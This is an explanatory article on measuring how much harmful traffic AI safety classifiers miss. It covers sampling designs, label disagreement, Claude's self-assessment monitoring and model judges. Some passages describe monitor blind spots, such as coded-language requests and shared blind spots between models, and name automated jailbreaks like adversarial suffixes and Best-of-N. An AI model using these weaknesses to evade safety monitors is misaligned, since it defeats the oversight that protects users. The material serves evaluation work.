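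A good filter can easily fail such a test. With a true recall of 99%, the filter would miss about eight conversations, and a random sample of 71,000 would contain none of them only about 55% of the time. When reviewers find *k* harmful conversations, the exact upper bound (the Clopper–Pearson bound) is the elusion rate at which the chance of finding *k* or fewer is 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *e*ⁱ (1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over *i* from 0 to *k*.

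With 3,000 reviews, each harmful conversation they find changes the result sharply:

| Harmful conversations found | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | Upper bound on misses | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 995 | 45% |
| 1 | 332 | 71% | 1,570 | 34% |
| 2 | 663 | 55% | 2,090 | 28% |
| 3 | 995 | 45% | 2,570 | 24% |

These figures are based on an exact count of 800 catches, which requires reviewers to have read all 5,000 flagged conversations and labelled them correctly. If they had read a random 500 and found 80 harmful, the true number of catches could be anywhere from about 650 to 970. Allowing for sampling error in both the flagged and unflagged conversations would reduce the lower bound on recall after a clean sample from 45% to about 35%. Wrongly labelling one harmless conversation in the unflagged sample as harmful would add 332 misses to the estimate.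 The result applies only to traffic like the million conversations in the example.

Estimates of recall from small samples also tend to be too high. In an example from *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, a search retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its true recall is 25%. Reviewers read 100 of the 2,000 retrieved documents and 100 of the 100,000 others. Their estimate averages 31% across all possible samples, because a sample with unusually few misses raises the estimate more than a sample with unusually many lowers it. The paper also tests several methods for calculating confidence intervals for recall. The normal approximation then common in legal work often produced intervals that contained the true recall less frequently than their stated confidence level. The best method simulated plausible numbers of relevant documents in both the retrieved and unretrieved sets.

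### How legal document review certifies recall

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents the other side validly requests. A company with millions of documents may use software to exclude most of them unread, and the other side will want evidence that the software did not exclude too many of the documents it requested. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois set out a sampling procedure for producing that evidence in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018).

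Under the order, a party that uses such software draws three random samples: 500 documents that its review marked as relevant, 500 that human reviewers marked as irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded. A lawyer who knows the case then labels all 3,000 in one mixed set, without knowing which group any document came from or how anyone labelled it before. The party scales up the number of relevant documents in each sample to the size of its group and calculates

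recall = found / (found + wrongly marked irrelevant + excluded unread).

The operator of a safety classifier could mix flagged and unflagged conversations in the same way, so that reviewers' labels don't depend on the classifier's.

The order describes a recall estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not enough to establish one. The parties must also look at the missed documents. If the samples suggest that many important documents remain, and that they don't just duplicate ones already found, the review has to continue.

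A sample of 2,000 can be enough in a lawsuit because relevant documents are fairly common. Suppose the software excludes 1,000,000 documents, the review finds 50,000 relevant ones among the rest, and a sample of 2,000 excluded documents contains no relevant ones. The software has excluded at most about 1,500 relevant documents, so recall is at least 97% if human reviewers made no mistakes. The filter in the earlier example had a larger clean sample but only 800 catches to compare with the possible misses.

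*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives the general rule that the sample size needed is inversely proportional to prevalence. A margin of error of five percentage points can require about 385 relevant documents. To find that many, reviewers would have to read about 3,850 documents if one in ten is relevant, and about 385,000 if one in a thousand is.

Legal teams have also learned that repeating a test makes it less reliable. They commonly search until few new documents turn up, sample the rest, and resume the search if the sample contains anything relevant. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* explains that teams who do this are more likely to stop on a lucky sample, so the recall they report is too high. The same applies to a developer who adjusts a filter and tests it again. If an inadequate filter has a 5% chance of passing each test, and the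 adjustments don't improve it, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests.

The same paper criticises a shortcut that avoids sampling the excluded documents. A team using it estimates the total number of relevant documents from an early random sample, then divides the number it has found by that estimate. If the early sample happens to contain too few relevant documents, the calculated recall can exceed 100%. An operator who divides a filter's catches by an uncertain estimate of prevalence would have the same problem. Mistakes can have consequences in court, where judges have sanctioned parties for missing their stated targets.

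### Stratified sampling

Most of the 3,000 random reviews in the example go to obviously harmless conversations. An operator can instead run a second classifier on the unflagged text, sort the conversations into groups (strata) by score, and review a larger share of the suspicious ones. To correct for the uneven selection, the operator gives each reviewed conversation an inverse-probability weight, which is one divided by its chance of selection.

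Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations from each of three strata:

| Second classifier's score | Unflagged conversations | Weight | Harmful conversations found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Medium | 90,000 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Low | 900,000 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated total is 190 misses. The classifier caught 800, so its estimated recall is 81%. The reviewers also have 21 actual misses to study, whereas a plain random sample of 3,000 would probably have contained one or none.

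However, stratifying gives a weaker guarantee. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean reviews of the low stratum allow up to 2,700 misses there. Adding those to the 190 would put recall at 22%, whereas a clean random sample of the same size would guarantee 45%. Stratifying saves labels only if the low stratum contains almost no harmful text. The operator can either trust the second classifier that this is so or review so much of the low stratum that there is no saving.

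Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, used this design for a different kind of classifier. The study collected files of written instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and had a language model pick out the security rules among 4,661 candidate passages. The model marked 870 passages as security rules, in two groups of 726 and 144, and rejected the other 3,791. Two annotators labelled 60 passages from each of the three groups without seeing the model's answers. Each labelled passage had a weight equal to the number of passages it represented, which was about 63 in the rejected group, 12 in the group of 726, and 2.4 in the group of 144.

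The weighted recall was 0.672, with a 95% interval from 0.523 to 0.867. The published figures imply that the annotators found about six security rules among the 60 rejected passages, which represent about 380 misses after weighting. Finding one more or one fewer would have changed recall by 0.03 or 0.04. Without the weights, recall would have appeared to be about 0.95, because two-thirds of the sample came from passages the model had marked. Security rules made up about a quarter of the candidates, so they were far more common than harmful conversations usually are.

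The recall of 0.672 applies only to the passages that reached the model, which had been selected by a search for words such as "must" and "never". Yan measured the search's recall separately. An annotator read 50 files in full and found 95 security rules, of which the search had retrieved 63, or 66.3% (interval 48.8% to 82.0%). Multiplying the two recalls gives an estimate of about 45% for the two stages together. Similarly, an operator who samples only what the first stage of a cascade escalates will measure the recall of the second stage alone.

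### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each item its own chance of selection, which rises with its risk score. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest runs every day to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. The chance of selecting a post is proportional to

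views × (*s*^γ + ε),

where *s* is the post's risk score and γ controls how strongly the system favours high scores. The small constant ε ensures that the system can select any post, however low its score. A language model labels the sampled posts, and the system weights each by the inverse of its chance of selection. Over a year of use, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size chosen by views alone. An operator could use the same method on unflagged conversations to estimate a filter's misses.

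Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%, but at γ = 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. With γ = 4, the few low-scoring posts in the sample have very large weights, so the estimate depends on which of them were drawn. A score that becomes less accurate over time also widens the interval, by 63% in their most severe test, but does not bias the estimate.

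In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine the two designs. They divide the data into strata, allocate labels to each stratum in proportion to its size, and choose items within it by score. The estimate is unbiased as long as every item that might be an error has some chance of selection. They tested the method on overall error rates rather than recall. With 100 labels from a set of handwritten digits, the method's mean squared error was about a ninth of random sampling's. On a small set of breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly. Adding strata made it better than random sampling, but they show that a badly matched score can remove the gain entirely.

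An unbiased method of estimating misses can still give a misleading result in almost every sample. Suppose a harmful conversation scores so low that it has a one in 5,000 chance of being selected. If the operator selects it, it adds 5,000 to the estimated misses. Otherwise it adds nothing, and the sample contains no sign that it exists. The estimates are correct on average over many samples, but most are too low and have intervals that are too narrow.

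In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested sampling methods on 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. They repeatedly sampled 2.5% of the payments and checked how often a 95% interval contained the true fraud rate. It did so 92% of the time with plain random sampling, but only 63%, 65% and 82% of the time with three methods that used a model's scores to choose payments. They suspect the main cause was the rarity of fraud, made worse by 39 frauds to which the model had given a probability below 1%. Methods guided by the scores would seldom select those payments. A safety classifier's misses may include many such cases, especially if the classifier used to guide the sampling resembles the one being measured.

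### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach chooses conversations at random and uses the second classifier's scores only in the calculation. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average prediction over all the data and correct it with the average error on a labelled sample. For a filter's misses, the formula is

elusion rate ≈ average score of all unflagged conversations + average of (label − score) in the reviewed sample,

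where the label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the score is the second classifier's probability that the conversation is harmful.

Suppose the second classifier's scores for the 995,000 unflagged conversations average 0.0004, which predicts 398 misses. The scores in a random sample of 3,000 should total about 1.2, but this sample happens to contain more high-scoring conversations than usual, and its scores total 2.0. Reviewers find two harmful conversations in it. Scaling up from those two alone would give 663 misses. But the second classifier also predicted two for this sample, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 398.

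If the scores are systematically wrong, the correction removes the error on average. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, list three assumptions behind this:

- **The labelled sample represents the rest.** A random sample does, but a set of conversations that moderators already suspected does not.
- **The classifier learned from other data.** If the operator trains it on the reviewed sample, its errors there look too small and the interval comes out too narrow. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with data on house prices.
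- **Every item has the inputs the classifier needs.** The operator must also pay to run the second classifier on all 995,000 conversations, which can be expensive if it is a large language model.

The method narrows the interval only if the scores predict the misses. In an ideal case, the second classifier scores 80% of the filter's misses near 1 and everything else near 0. The operator would then need about a fifth as many labels as with a plain random sample. But if the second classifier also scores the filter's misses as harmless, there is no gain, and poor scores can even widen the interval.

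The standard interval is also too narrow when reviewers find no misses. Its width depends mainly on how much (label − score) varies within the sample. If all 3,000 labels are 0 and all the scores are close to 0, that difference barely varies and the interval shrinks to nearly a single point, while the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 995 misses. In the test on card payments, where samples usually contained a few frauds, prediction-powered intervals contained the true rate 92% of the time, the same as intervals from plain random sampling.

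### Capture-recapture with two detectors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and later catching a second group. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that if every animal is equally likely to be caught, the tagged share of the second group should roughly match that of the whole population. Software engineers have used the method since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's findings as one catch.

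An operator can treat the filter's catches as the tagged animals and use a second detector, such as a different classifier or a keyword search, for the second catch. Suppose the filter catches 800 harmful conversations, the second detector catches 500, and 400 appear on both lists. The filter caught 400 of the second detector's 500, so its estimated recall is 80% and the estimated total is 800/0.8, or 1,000. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a variant called the Chapman estimate,

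*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of items on both. It also gives about 1,000 here, and it still works when the lists have nothing in common.

The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, so a conversation the filter misses is no harder for the second detector to catch than one the filter catches. Suppose the service also has 1,000 harmful conversations in coded language that neither detector recognises. The three counts would not change, so the operator would still estimate a recall of 80%, but the true recall would be 40%. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) notes that cases missed by every detector are unobservable by definition. Two classifiers trained on similar data probably miss many of the same conversations, so this method will tend to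 overstate recall.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies capture-recapture to document review and gives two rules for estimating recall. The optimistic rule divides the number of relevant documents found by the estimated total, and the conservative rule divides it by the upper end of the interval around that total. The conservative rule allows for chance variation in the overlap between detectors, but not for documents that no detector can recognise.

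False alarms on a list have the opposite effect. If one list contains all 1,000 harmful conversations and the other has 500 entries, 100 of them harmless, the estimated total is 1,000 × 500/400, or 1,250, which makes recall look worse than it is. Reviewers therefore need to confirm what the second detector flagged before the operator compares the lists.

The operator can guarantee independence by using a random sample of all traffic as the second catch. But 3,000 random conversations from this service would contain only a few harmful ones, so the operator would again need to review tens of thousands.

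### Planted test items

An evaluator can write harmful messages instead of searching for them, send them through the filter, and count how many it flags. If the filter flags all 59 messages in a test, its recall on messages of that kind is above 95% at 95% confidence, because a filter with 95% recall would flag all 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹).

Elusion sampling needed 71,000 reviews, none of which found harm, to show the same recall. If the filter's recall were 95%, the million conversations would include 842 harmful ones, and a random sample of 71,000 from all traffic would contain about 60 of them. The two methods provide about the same statistical evidence, and nearly all the extra work in elusion sampling comes from finding the harmful conversations.

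*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* gives exact bounds for tests of this size. To show a recall of 80%, a search must find 14 of 14 known relevant documents, 28 of 30, or 135 of 158. But these bounds apply to documents drawn at random from the relevant ones in the collection. For one topic in the paper's experiments, reviewers would have to read about 410 irrelevant documents to find each relevant one. Planted messages avoid this reading because the evaluator chooses them, but for the same reason they may not resemble the harmful messages that users send.

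Suppose a filter catches 98% of plainly worded harmful requests and 30% of coded ones. An evaluator who plants 500 plain requests will measure a recall of about 98%, give or take one or two percentage points. If 40% of the harmful requests from real users are coded, the filter's true recall is 71%. Planting more plain requests would only narrow the confidence interval around 98%.

Evaluators can make planted sets more realistic by including misses that reviewers found in random samples of traffic, but these sets still leave out any kind of miss that nobody has found. Planted items are more dependable for detecting sudden changes. If a filter caught 490 of 500 planted messages yesterday and catches 400 of the same messages today, the filter has changed, whatever users are sending.

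## Who decides what is harmful: disagreement and imperfect labels

The sampling methods in the previous section all rely on reviewers to label conversations correctly. But reviewers overlook things, interpret rules differently and disagree about what is harmful. Their errors can make a filter's recall look higher or lower than it is, and a larger sample does not remove this bias.

### Slips, unclear rules and differences of judgement

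When two people label the same message differently, one of them may have overlooked something. The policy may also be unclear about the case, so each reviewer interprets it differently. Or they may agree on what the policy means but not on whether the message breaks it. For example, two chemists applying the same rule against helping poisoners could still disagree about whether a particular paragraph would help.

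In de-identification, most disagreements between labelers are oversights. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* compares the labels of clinicians who marked identifying words in the same records. When their labels were scored against each other, recall was 98.6% and precision was 96.7%. Every discrepancy was a word that one clinician had not noticed, and once they had seen the word, they never disagreed about whether it was an identifier.

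Unclear rules are rarer in this field, but they exist. Neamatullah and colleagues put three items from their nursing notes in an "undefined" category. One was a hospital policy number that might reveal which hospital had treated the patient.

Safety policies leave larger gaps for researchers to fill. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of language models that judge whether replies are harmful, had people rate replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, because the model had tried to comply. They also counted every reply rated 3 or higher as harmful. Level 3 covers replies that give some relevant information but with significant caveats or incomplete instructions. Another team could reasonably start at level 4, and many of the same replies would then count as harmless.

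An evaluator can find the cause of a disagreement by showing each reviewer the other's label and reason. If one of them changes their mind at once, the label was a slip, and having a second person read every item will catch many similar slips. If they cite different readings of the policy, the policy's owner can decide which reading applies. Neither a second reader nor a decision from the policy's owner will resolve differences of judgement, so the evaluator can only report how much recall depends on them.

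### How much human readers miss

Neamatullah and colleagues measured how many identifiers their clinicians found, alone and in combination. They counted an identifier as found by a combination if any of its members marked it.

| Readers | Lowest recall | Highest recall | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 63% | 94% | 81% |
| Two clinicians combined | 89% | 98% | 94% |
| Three clinicians combined | 98% | 99% | 98% |

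If each clinician missed 19% of the identifiers independently of the others, two together would miss about 4% (0.19²) and three about 0.7% (0.19³). In fact, two missed 6% and three missed 2%, so some identifiers were probably hard for everyone to spot.

Combining readers lowered precision only slightly, from 98% for one clinician to 97% for two or three, but it took more time. The team measured resident clinicians reading 18,000 words an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 19 hours to read the whole collection, and three would need 56 hours in total.

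Nobody can measure the adjudicated panel's recall, because its labels are the reference standard. The team considers it almost perfect because three readers had already found 98% of the identifiers in the final list and a highly sensitive program had searched for the rest. But if the readers and the program all missed an identifier, it is not on the list, and every figure in the table is slightly too high.

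These figures also affect the team's test on new notes, where it calculated a recall of 0.943 from the 27 leftover identifiers that reviewers found per 100,000 words. If the reviewers found only 81% of what was left, like the average clinician, the true number was about 33 per 100,000 words and recall was 0.93. If they found 63%, like the worst clinician, recall was 0.91. The cash prize for finding the most may have made the reviewers more careful than the clinicians. But the identifiers that the software missed may also have been unusually hard for people to recognise.

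### What Cohen's kappa measures

Two reviewers who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

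The same percentage of agreement can produce very different kappas. Suppose two reviewers label 1,000 messages from a balanced test set and 1,000 from a set where harm is rare:

| | Balanced set | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both label harmful | 450 | 10 |
| Only the first labels harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Only the second labels harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Both label harmless | 450 | 890 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
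| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the second set, the reviewers agree on only 10 of the 110 messages that at least one of them called harmful. The 90% agreement comes almost entirely from obviously harmless messages. A kappa from a balanced test set therefore gives little idea of how well reviewers would agree on live traffic.

Published agreement figures for safety data are often plain percentages. The model jury that labelled the data for Iris Content Guard agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests. If each side called 46% of the requests harmful, the share in the classifier's test set, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.76. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked 90 assignments by hired labellers and agreed with 95% of the labels. If 22% of those items were harmful, as in the full data, kappa would be about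 0.85. The clinicians in the de-identification benchmark reached a kappa of 0.895, measured character by character. These three figures use different units and different mixes of items, so they can't be used to rank the datasets by label quality.

Kappa also does not show whether reviewers are right. If two reviewers find the same 850 of 1,000 harmful messages and mark nothing else, their kappa is 1, although both missed 150. Labels with a low kappa can still be useful in combination, because reviewers who miss different messages will together find most of the harmful ones. Kappa does not distinguish mistakes from differences of judgement, and it treats a disagreement about an insult the same as one about a weapon.

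### How wrong labels change recall

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items labelled harmful, but 100 of them are in fact harmless. The filter catches 95% of the 900 truly harmful items, which is 855. It also flags 20 of the 100 mislabelled items, far above its usual false positive rate, probably because items that a reviewer mistook for harmful resemble harmful ones. The evaluator counts 875 catches out of 1,000 and reports a recall of 87.5% instead of 95%.

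In general,

measured recall = (1 − *w*)*r* + *wg*,

where *r* is true recall, *w* is the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong, and *g* is the share of those mislabelled items that the filter flags. A perfect filter, which flagged all 900 harmful items and none of the others, would score only 90% on this test set. A filter that repeated the reviewers' mistakes would score 100%. A developer who trained and tested on labels from the same source could therefore mistake a worse filter for a better one.

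Harmful items that reviewers miss can have the opposite effect. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful items, the filter catches 800, and the reviewers find 850. The filter's measured recall then depends on which 850 the reviewers find.

| What the reviewers find | Filter's catches among the 850 | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of the filter's catches and 85% of its misses | 680 | 80% |
| All 800 catches and only 50 of the 200 misses | 800 | 94% |
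| All 200 misses and 650 of the 800 catches | 650 | 76% |

In every row, the filter's true recall is 80% and the reviewers' own recall is 85%. Incomplete labels still give the right recall estimate on average if the reviewers' misses are unrelated to the filter's. The second row is the dangerous one, because the reviewers tend to miss the same harmful requests as the filter, which makes its measured recall too high. This can happen when requests are in an unfamiliar language or the slang of a small group, or when reviewers can see the filter's verdict and defer to it.

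### Deciding which misses count

An evaluator can also change recall by leaving a whole type of item out of the count. *Development and evaluation of a de-identification procedure for a case register* (Fernandes, Cloete and colleagues, 2013) describes CRIS, a research database of psychiatric records from the South London and Maudsley NHS trust. For each patient, the software takes the names, dates, addresses and numbers that staff have entered in dedicated fields and masks them wherever they appear in the notes. It misses nicknames that nobody entered and misspelt names, such as "Jie" for "Joe" in the paper's invented example.

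The researchers write that they excluded misspelt and unlisted identifiers from the first part of the evaluation because they had not designed the software to catch them. In 500 notes, the software correctly masked 3,573 identifiers and missed 89. All 89 were of the excluded kinds, with 63 misspelt and 26 never entered in the dedicated fields. Leaving these 89 out would make recall 100%.

The published recall is 97.6%, which equals 3,573/(3,573 + 89), so the calculation seems to include the 89 after all. A reader relying on the method description would think that the 2.4% of misses were correctly spelt, listed identifiers, and that the misspelt ones were additional misses.

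A second test covered only first and last names in 20 notes, and the software missed 22 of the 191 names, a recall of 88.5%. Names, including nicknames, made up 52 of the 89 misses in the first test, so they may be harder for this software than dates or addresses. With only 20 notes, a few patients whose names are hard to detect could also explain much of the difference between the two tests.

Fernandes and colleagues treated misspellings separately because the committees that oversaw the database judged that an isolated misspelling or nickname would not reveal who a patient was. That judgment concerns how much harm a miss does, which is separate from whether the software missed something.

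The developer of a safety classifier faces the same choice over messages in languages the classifier does not support. If the classifier catches 95% of 900 harmful messages in English and 40% of 100 in other languages, its recall is 95% on the text it was built for and 89.5% on everything the policy forbids. The developer may need the 95% figure to check that the classifier works as intended, but the 89.5% figure reflects how much harmful text users can get past it.

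### Adjudication

In adjudication, a more senior reviewer settles the cases on which others disagree. This works if the adjudicator is more reliable than the reviewers and if errors show up as disagreements. If the reviewers all make the same error, the adjudicator never sees the item. Neamatullah and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the adjudicator a program's results as well as those of three people.

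A quicker version has experts recheck only the items on which the filter and the original labels disagree. This tends to make measured recall too high. In the first row of the table above, the reviewers found 680 of the filter's 800 catches and 170 of its 200 misses. The experts would correct the 120 catches that the reviewers had labelled harmless and confirm the 170 misses, but they would never see the 30 harmful items that both the filter and the reviewers had passed. Measured recall would rise from the correct 80% to 800/970, or 82.5%. To avoid this, the evaluator also needs to send the experts a random sample of the items on which the filter and the labels agree.

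### Correcting for known label error

If the evaluator knows how often the labels are wrong, the formula for measured recall can be solved for the true recall:

*r* = (measured recall − *wg*) / (1 − *w*).

For the test set with 100 mislabelled items, this gives a true recall of (0.875 − 0.1 × 0.2)/0.9, or 95%. Experts can estimate *w* and *g* by relabelling a random sample of the items labelled harmful, both flagged and unflagged. A wrong guess at *g* would change this estimate. With the same measured recall, true recall would be 92% if the filter flagged half the mislabelled items instead of a fifth, and 97% if it flagged none.

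A similar correction applies to a random sample of unflagged traffic. Let *q* be the share of the sample that reviewers label harmful, *s* the reviewers' recall and *f* their false positive rate. The true elusion rate is then

*e* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

When harm is rare, a tiny error in *f* can make the result badly wrong. Suppose the filter has caught 800 harmful conversations and passed 995,000 conversations. Reviewers read 100,000 of the passed conversations and label 60 harmful, so *q* is 0.06%. The reviewers' recall is 80%.

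| Reviewers' false positive rate | Estimated misses | Estimated recall of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 373 | 68% |
| 0.04% | 249 | 76% |
| 0.05% | 124 | 87% |
| 0.06% | 0 | 100% |

An evaluator is unlikely to know a false positive rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point. A rate measured on a balanced test set would not help, because the harmless items there tend to be harder to classify than those in ordinary traffic. Having experts reread all 60 conversations labelled harmful is easier and removes most false alarms. Finding the harmful conversations that the reviewers missed among the other 99,940 is much more work, so the evaluator still needs to estimate the reviewers' recall, perhaps by planting known harmful conversations in their queue.

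### Dawid–Skene and other latent-class models

The statisticians Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method in 1979 that estimates error rates without any expert labels. It is a latent-class model, meaning that it treats the true label of each item as unknown and infers it from the pattern of answers. The calculation alternates between two estimates:

1. Start by taking the majority label as the truth for each item.
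2. Use those labels to estimate each reviewer's recall and false positive rate.
3. Use the rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful, giving more weight to reliable reviewers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose 10% of items are harmful and three reviewers have the following rates:

| Reviewer | Recall | False positive rate | Label for this item |
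|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | Harmful |
| B | 70% | 5% | Harmless |
| C | 60% | 30% | Harmless |

The chance that an item is harmful and gets these three labels is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.0108. The chance that it is harmless and gets them is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.0120. The probability that this item is harmful is therefore 0.0108/(0.0108 + 0.0120), or 47%, although a majority vote would have labelled it harmless.

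An evaluator can include the filter as one of the reviewers and estimate its recall in the same calculation. The method needs at least three sets of labels. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of answers, and the shares of those patterns provide seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the prevalence and two error rates for each reviewer. Two reviewers provide only three numbers for five unknowns. Other latent-class models need only two reviewers because they compare two groups of items that differ in prevalence, but they assume that each reviewer's error rates are the same in both groups.

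The basic model also assumes that reviewers err independently given a message's true label. Like capture-recapture, it overstates recall when the filter and the reviewers all miss the same messages. If the filter and the reviewers all fail to recognise the same 200 of 1,000 harmful messages, and each independently catches 90% of the other 800 with no false alarms, the model would put the filter's recall at 90% instead of 72%. The model would fit the data perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

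Another difficulty is that the model assumes every item has one true label, so it treats differences of judgement as errors. If a third of reviewers sincerely consider a kind of joke to be harassment, the model will score them as less accurate.

### Strict and lenient readings

An evaluator can instead leave such disputes unresolved and report recall under more than one reading. A strict reading counts an item as harmful only if every reviewer labelled it so, and a lenient one counts it if any reviewer did. Suppose three reviewers each label the same test set, and 1,000 messages get at least one "harmful" label:

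| Reviewers who labelled the message harmful | Messages | Caught by the filter | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 600 | 582 | 97% |
| Two | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| One | 200 | 90 | 45% |

The filter's recall is 97% on the strict reading, 91.5% by majority vote and 82% on the lenient reading. Publishing only the 97% figure would hide that the filter often misses borderline messages. Leaving disputed items out of the test set also hides this.

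The gap between the readings shows how much depends on the choice of policy only if the disputes come from differences in judgement rather than mistakes. The lenient figure is more accurate if most of the single labels come from one attentive reviewer who noticed what the others had missed, while the strict figure is closer to the truth if they come from careless reviewers who marked harmless messages. Sorting a sample of the disputes by cause would show which is the case. The true recall can also lie outside the range, since none of the three figures includes harmful messages that all the reviewers overlooked.

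### A stronger model as the reference

Human labels are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly compare a cheap classifier with a more capable one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has its Claude models assess their own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction requesting a safety assessment. The assessment records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

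On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These rates are measured against the stronger classifier's labels, so the first two equal recall only if those labels are correct and complete.

Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. Its true recall is 62% if it catches none of the other 200 and 82% if it catches them all. The lower end is more plausible if the two models tend to miss the same conversations.

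False alarms by the stronger classifier could instead make 78% too low. If 20 of every 100 conversations it flags are harmless, and self-assessment correctly passes all 20, then self-assessment catches 78 of the 80 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier found, or 97.5%. False alarms may partly explain why agreement is higher on high-priority cases, which are probably less ambiguous.

The false positive rate has the same limitation. A harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags would count as a false alarm. This may well happen, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

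The way Anthropic trained the system makes shared blind spots more likely. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude learned from example assessments written by a more capable teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview. Further training rewarded Claude when its priority scores were close to the teacher's. The report adds that Claude will also miss harm that the teacher misses. If the teacher or a close relative also supplied the reference labels, the test partly measures how well Claude copied the teacher.

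凤凰网 also describes a test that provides evidence against mere copying. The researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and the share of such conversations that Claude caught hardly fell. Claude must therefore have applied a more general idea of harm. The two models could still share blind spots, since they can have learned the same general idea from similar data. 凤凰网 also reports that across four model sizes, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, with the false positive rate held at 1%. Larger models may recognise more harm, or their judgements may more closely resemble those of a large reference model.

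A model used as a reference can apply a long policy to every conversation, and fatigue doesn't affect it, so it may make fewer slips than a person. It can also label far more text. But its errors are likely to be systematic, so labelling more text with the same model will not average them out. People can easily check its precision, but checking its recall again requires finding rare misses.

### Model judges on attacked text

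Model judges are least dependable when someone has deliberately tried to get harmful text out of a model. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers gave four open language models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, both directly and through four automated attacks. One attack adds a string of characters to the request and adjusts the string until the model is likely to comply. Another, called Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful.

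A judge model called StrongREJECT then scored the replies. People labelled 6,642 of those it classified as harmful, and agreed that only 1,437 (22%) were. An evaluator who used StrongREJECT's labels for these replies as the reference standard would badly underestimate a good filter's recall. A filter that caught 95% of the truly harmful replies and flagged a fifth of the others would appear to have a recall of 36%.

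The researchers tested four other judges from 2024 on 2,746 of the labelled replies, half of them harmful. On average, these judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For one judge, JailJudge, the researchers calculated the chance that a harmful reply gets a higher score than a harmless one. Random scoring would give 50%. On replies from one of the language models, JailJudge's result ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

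The judges' accuracy on all replies would be higher than these results suggest, because people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. This means StrongREJECT had misjudged every harmless reply in the test. The test left out the harmless replies it had judged correctly, which the other judges would probably get right more often too. This may explain why the judges also did badly on replies to direct requests, where the HarmBench judge was right about only 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% from Gemma-27B. Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had passed, so the data cannot show what share of all harmful replies any of the judges would catch. More capable judges may do better than these four.

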